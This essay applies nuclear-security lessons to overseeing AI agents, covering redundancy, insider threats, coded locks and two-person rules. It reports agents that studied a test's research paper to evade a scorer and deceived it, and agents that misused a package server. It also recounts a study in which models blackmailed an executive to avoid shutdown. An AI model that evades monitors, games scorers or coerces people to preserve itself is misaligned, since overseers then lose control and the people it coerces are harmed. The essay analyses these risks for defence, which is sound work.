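After the September 11 attacks, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons why this could backfire.

One was common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure, which he illustrated with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops. But an engine can also catch fire and destroy the others. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. If each engine fails with probability *p* and the plane can fly on any one of its *n* engines, the chance of losing the plane is

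$$1-(1-0.4p)^n+(0.6p)^n.$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine destroys the rest, and the last term gives the chance that they all stop without destroying one another. With *p* set at an unrealistic 10 percent to make the effect easy to see, the chance of disaster is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four. Two engines are still the best choice if *p* is much smaller. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

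This is worse than the beta-factor model predicts, because each addition creates a new way to defeat the whole system, whereas in that model a fifth barrier of the same kind merely adds almost no protection. In a guard force, a guard working for the attackers is the equivalent of an engine that catches fire.

Sagan's next reason was social shirking. Guards, unlike engines, know that they have colleagues and may leave a problem to them. Something like this happened at Y-12 in 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four fences and set off several alarms. A new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall, assumed it was construction work, and did not look.

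The last reason, which he called overcompensation, is that people take greater risks when they believe a backup will protect them. Laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. Sagan thought Challenger's second rubber seal had the same effect. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, dropped their support for a delay when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. He thought this explained why nobody demanded more time that night, which Vaughan had not explained.

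The design researcher Don Norman added a fourth problem in *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004). When a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat it. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords they can't remember.

Bunn accepted that guards are not interchangeable parts, but he showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depended on the numbers Sagan chose. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard stops an attack 75 percent of the time, and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by a fixed proportion for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming their efforts are independent.

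| Number of guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that adding a sixth guard leaves a site with no protection, which is hard to believe when so many sites employ far more than six. Bunn argued that theory alone could not settle which curve is right, and he gave reasons why more guards might help. Some guards at American plants had said they would run from a real attack because they expected to lose, and guards in a larger force might stand and fight. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be.

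Other specialists were less sympathetic to Sagan. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought an earlier article in the same journal, which Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* identifies as Sagan's, had overemphasized the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation in which infiltrators could make a guard force less effective as it grew. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause such a decline, but it left the system more exposed to an infiltrator. The simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan, so it shows that they can produce the effect, not that they have done so at any real site, and Sagan himself had claimed little more than that.

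Sagan's warning about common-mode error applies more strongly to AI than to guards. A developer who adds an AI monitor adds another system that may be misaligned, and has probably given it access to sensitive records or some control over what other agents may do. Bunn's remedy of outnumbering the traitor also fails, because twenty copies of a model share the same faults and could be no harder to subvert than one.

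Shirking carries over most clearly to the people who review an agent's work, who may read it less carefully once they know that a model has already checked it. It is easier to test whether a model also checks less carefully when it expects another check than it was to test this in guards. Bunn wanted data from occasional mock battles, while a laboratory could give a model the same thousand files with and without a line saying that someone else will review them.

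Norman's problem seems the closest match to the July intrusion, since agents first misused the package server to look for files their tasks required. But his workers prop the door open to do the job their employer wants done. The agents on the message board went well beyond that when they set out to deceive a scorer.

### Trusted people who betray their organization

Bunn and Sagan wrote their 2014 guide to insider threats for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and covered the subject further in an edited book, *Insider Threats* (2016). An insider threat is the risk of harm by someone who already has authorized access. Insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Because nuclear sites have few public cases, Bunn and Sagan drew the guide's ten lessons from mistakes made in many kinds of organization.

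One case is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 she sent troops against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats followed, her security staff brought in extra guards but prepared for an attack from outside. Some officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused because she could not claim to lead a secular government while removing people of one religion from her own house. On October 31, two of her Sikh guards shot her, one of them a long-serving bodyguard and her personal favourite.

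Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not treat their liking for someone as evidence of that person's loyalty, and should not overrule security staff for political reasons. They also treat guards as potential insider threats. In one collection of cases from guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts. Insiders sometimes conspire, although none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

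Gandhi's reason for not moving her Sikh guards deserves more weight than the guide gives it, because moving them would have treated many loyal people as suspects because of their religion. Restrictions on every guard would have avoided that insult, but a rule that guards must work in pairs would not have saved her, since the two guards who killed her were acting together.

Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI while he spied for Moscow, and in 2001 he pleaded guilty to fifteen counts. He knew how the bureau looked for spies. He searched its database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, changed how he contacted the Russians when he felt at risk, and avoided jobs that required a lie-detector test.

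Bunn and Sagan use this to criticize their own field. Many people in nuclear security trained as safety engineers, who protect against accidents and natural disasters. They may believe that a system is secure once it can beat the specified attackers on the routes its designers identified. But "reactive adversaries" watch the system and look for another route, and insiders are in the best position to do so. The guide advises managers to recruit people who think like hackers to look for weaknesses, and to watch most closely the people who know most about the defences.

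That advice applies to AI almost unchanged. OpenAI's agents read the research paper behind their test to work out how a scorer might catch them, which is similar to an insider searching a database for their own name. A developer following the guide would want to know what its models have learned about its monitoring, including from published research in their training data.

The advice about motives carries over much less well. Hanssen wanted money, excitement and proof of his own cleverness, all of which a colleague could have understood. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 percent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion, and 97 percent of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or colleague. Managers can respond to such patterns by handling complaints fairly, restraining bullying bosses and noticing when an employee becomes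 bitter. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes a model act against its instructions, and before July 2026 few people would have thought to include a wish to deceive an imaginary scorer.

### Weapons that must always work and never work

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described a dilemma in the command of nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when someone with authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. For example, requiring a code that only the president's staff can send prevents a mad or disloyal officer from firing the weapon, but it also prevents a loyal officer from firing it after an enemy has destroyed the communications.

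The "never" side has to deal with both accidents and people. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* lists isolation, incompatibility and inoperability as the measures engineers rely on against accidents. Designers isolate the parts that fire the weapon from stray electricity, make the arming signal so unusual that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate it, and choose components that a fire or crash will disable before the protections fail. These measures work well against accidents, but they were not meant to stop a determined person who has the weapon and time to study it.

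Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, are meant to stop people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without authorization. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where he worried that local commanders or allied governments might use the weapons without his approval. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, so a thief can't try them all.

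The "always" side resisted the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force's bomber and missile command kept the locks on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, so that codes would not delay a launch in a war. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the locks were officially in place for years while the people responsible for them made them ineffective.

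Of the methods in this section, the coded lock carries over best to AI because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Software that requires an outside code before it releases a payment or opens a network connection will restrain a model whether it is confused or scheming. But a warhead has only one dangerous function to lock, while an agent that can write and run programs has more dangerous actions than anyone can list. The agent may also be able to tamper with the lock. And AI companies feel the "always" pressure every day, since customers complain at once about an agent that stops to ask permission, while an agent that should have stopped may cause no visible trouble for months.

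Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule, according to Bunn.

The two-person rule assumes that two people are unlikely to go wrong together. If one officer in a thousand would take part in an unauthorized launch, and the two officers are independent, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. With two copies of the same model, the figure would be close to one in a thousand, because whatever made one copy willing would probably make the other willing too. Using models from different companies would help, though perhaps less than it seems, since companies train on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods. Pairing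 a model with a person keeps two separate minds, but the person has to understand what the model proposes in the time available.

The two-person rule can also fail with people. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. The thieves took members of both managers' families hostage. Subverting two copies of a model could be easier, because a single misleading document could deceive both.

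The American military also screens people before they work with nuclear weapons, through its personnel reliability program. Officials examine a candidate's medical, financial and disciplinary history, and supervisors keep watching for problems such as drinking, debt or depression. In the 1970s and 1980s the program removed thousands of people a year. Civilian plants have similar rules. The NRC intends them to provide reasonable assurance that staff are "trustworthy, reliable and free from impairment", in the words of the law firm Pillsbury.

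Screening misses a lot, even with people. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Sagan told Stanford News (2017), in an interview about the book on insider threats, that background checks do not solve the problem.

Screening a model would be harder than screening a person in that no one can yet predict a model's behavior from its training record, whereas investigators know from many past cases how to interpret a person's debts or arrests. It would be easier in that evaluators could copy the model and watch how the copies respond to a hundred different temptations, which is impossible with a human candidate. The results would apply to every copy of the model, so the testing would be worth the effort, but a mistake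 would do much more harm than clearing one bad officer.

### AI models as insiders

Several groups have compared AI models to insiders since 2025, though they do not all mean the same thing. In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers led by Rohin Shah proposed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers treat a possibly misaligned model much as a company would treat an untrusted insider. They presented this as a second line of defence in case training failed to produce an aligned model.

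In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, described models themselves as potential insider threats. The researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies control of an email account in an invented firm. In the best-known test, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Most of the models often blackmailed him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had closed off the harmless ways for the model to protect itself, and said they knew of no such case in real use. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can act like a disgruntled employee than that models are likely to do so in ordinary use.

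Security companies use the comparison more loosely. In January 2026 Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks called AI agents a new insider threat. She was largely concerned that companies give agents wide access and outsiders could then take control of them. That risk is closer to the Northern Bank robbery, where the thieves allegedly forced loyal staff to help, than to Hanssen's spying.

One natural objection to the comparison is that it assumes what it ought to prove. A company that treats its model as an insider has already cast it as an adversary, and the resulting restrictions may look like evidence that misalignment is real. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, could reasonably argue against restrictions designed for a threat that may not exist.

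Security planners reply that they don't wait for proof of guilt before taking precautions. Casinos and diamond mines check their staff at the door, and banks require two signatures on large payments, without accusing anyone. US rules require nuclear plants to prepare for an internal threat even if every employee is loyal, and Bunn and Sagan say that measures against insider theft are needed even when a manager believes all the staff are trustworthy.

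The reply is sound but incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving programs only the access they need, which makes sense whether the danger is a bug, a hijacker or a misaligned model. This precaution also doesn't depend on assuming malice. International guidelines define an insider threat in terms of malicious intent, and Bunn and Sagan criticize them for it. Their example is Bruce Ivins, the American government scientist who investigators believe mailed anthrax spores in 2001. He seems to have wanted to revive interest in his vaccine research, probably without intending to kill anyone, but five people died. An organization could likewise treat a model as an insider because it has access and might do harm, without claiming to know its goals.

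The reply can't settle how much to spend. A design basis threat specifies how strong a plant should assume its attackers are, but not how likely they are to come. Because the same is true for AI models, one company could stop at cheap limits on access while another slows its research by reviewing everything its agents do, and both could claim to follow the principle. People who think misalignment is unlikely will want the first arrangement, so they will still disagree about spending with people who think it is more likely.

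AI companies that adopt nuclear security's methods may also adopt its secrecy. Bunn and Sagan observed that operators of nuclear plants routinely shared reports of accidents and near misses through international bodies, but had no comparable system for security incidents, which sites preferred to keep private. They thought this was one reason organizations kept making the same mistakes about insiders. An AI company that classified its models' misbehaviour as a security matter would have an acceptable reason not to tell its competitors about it.
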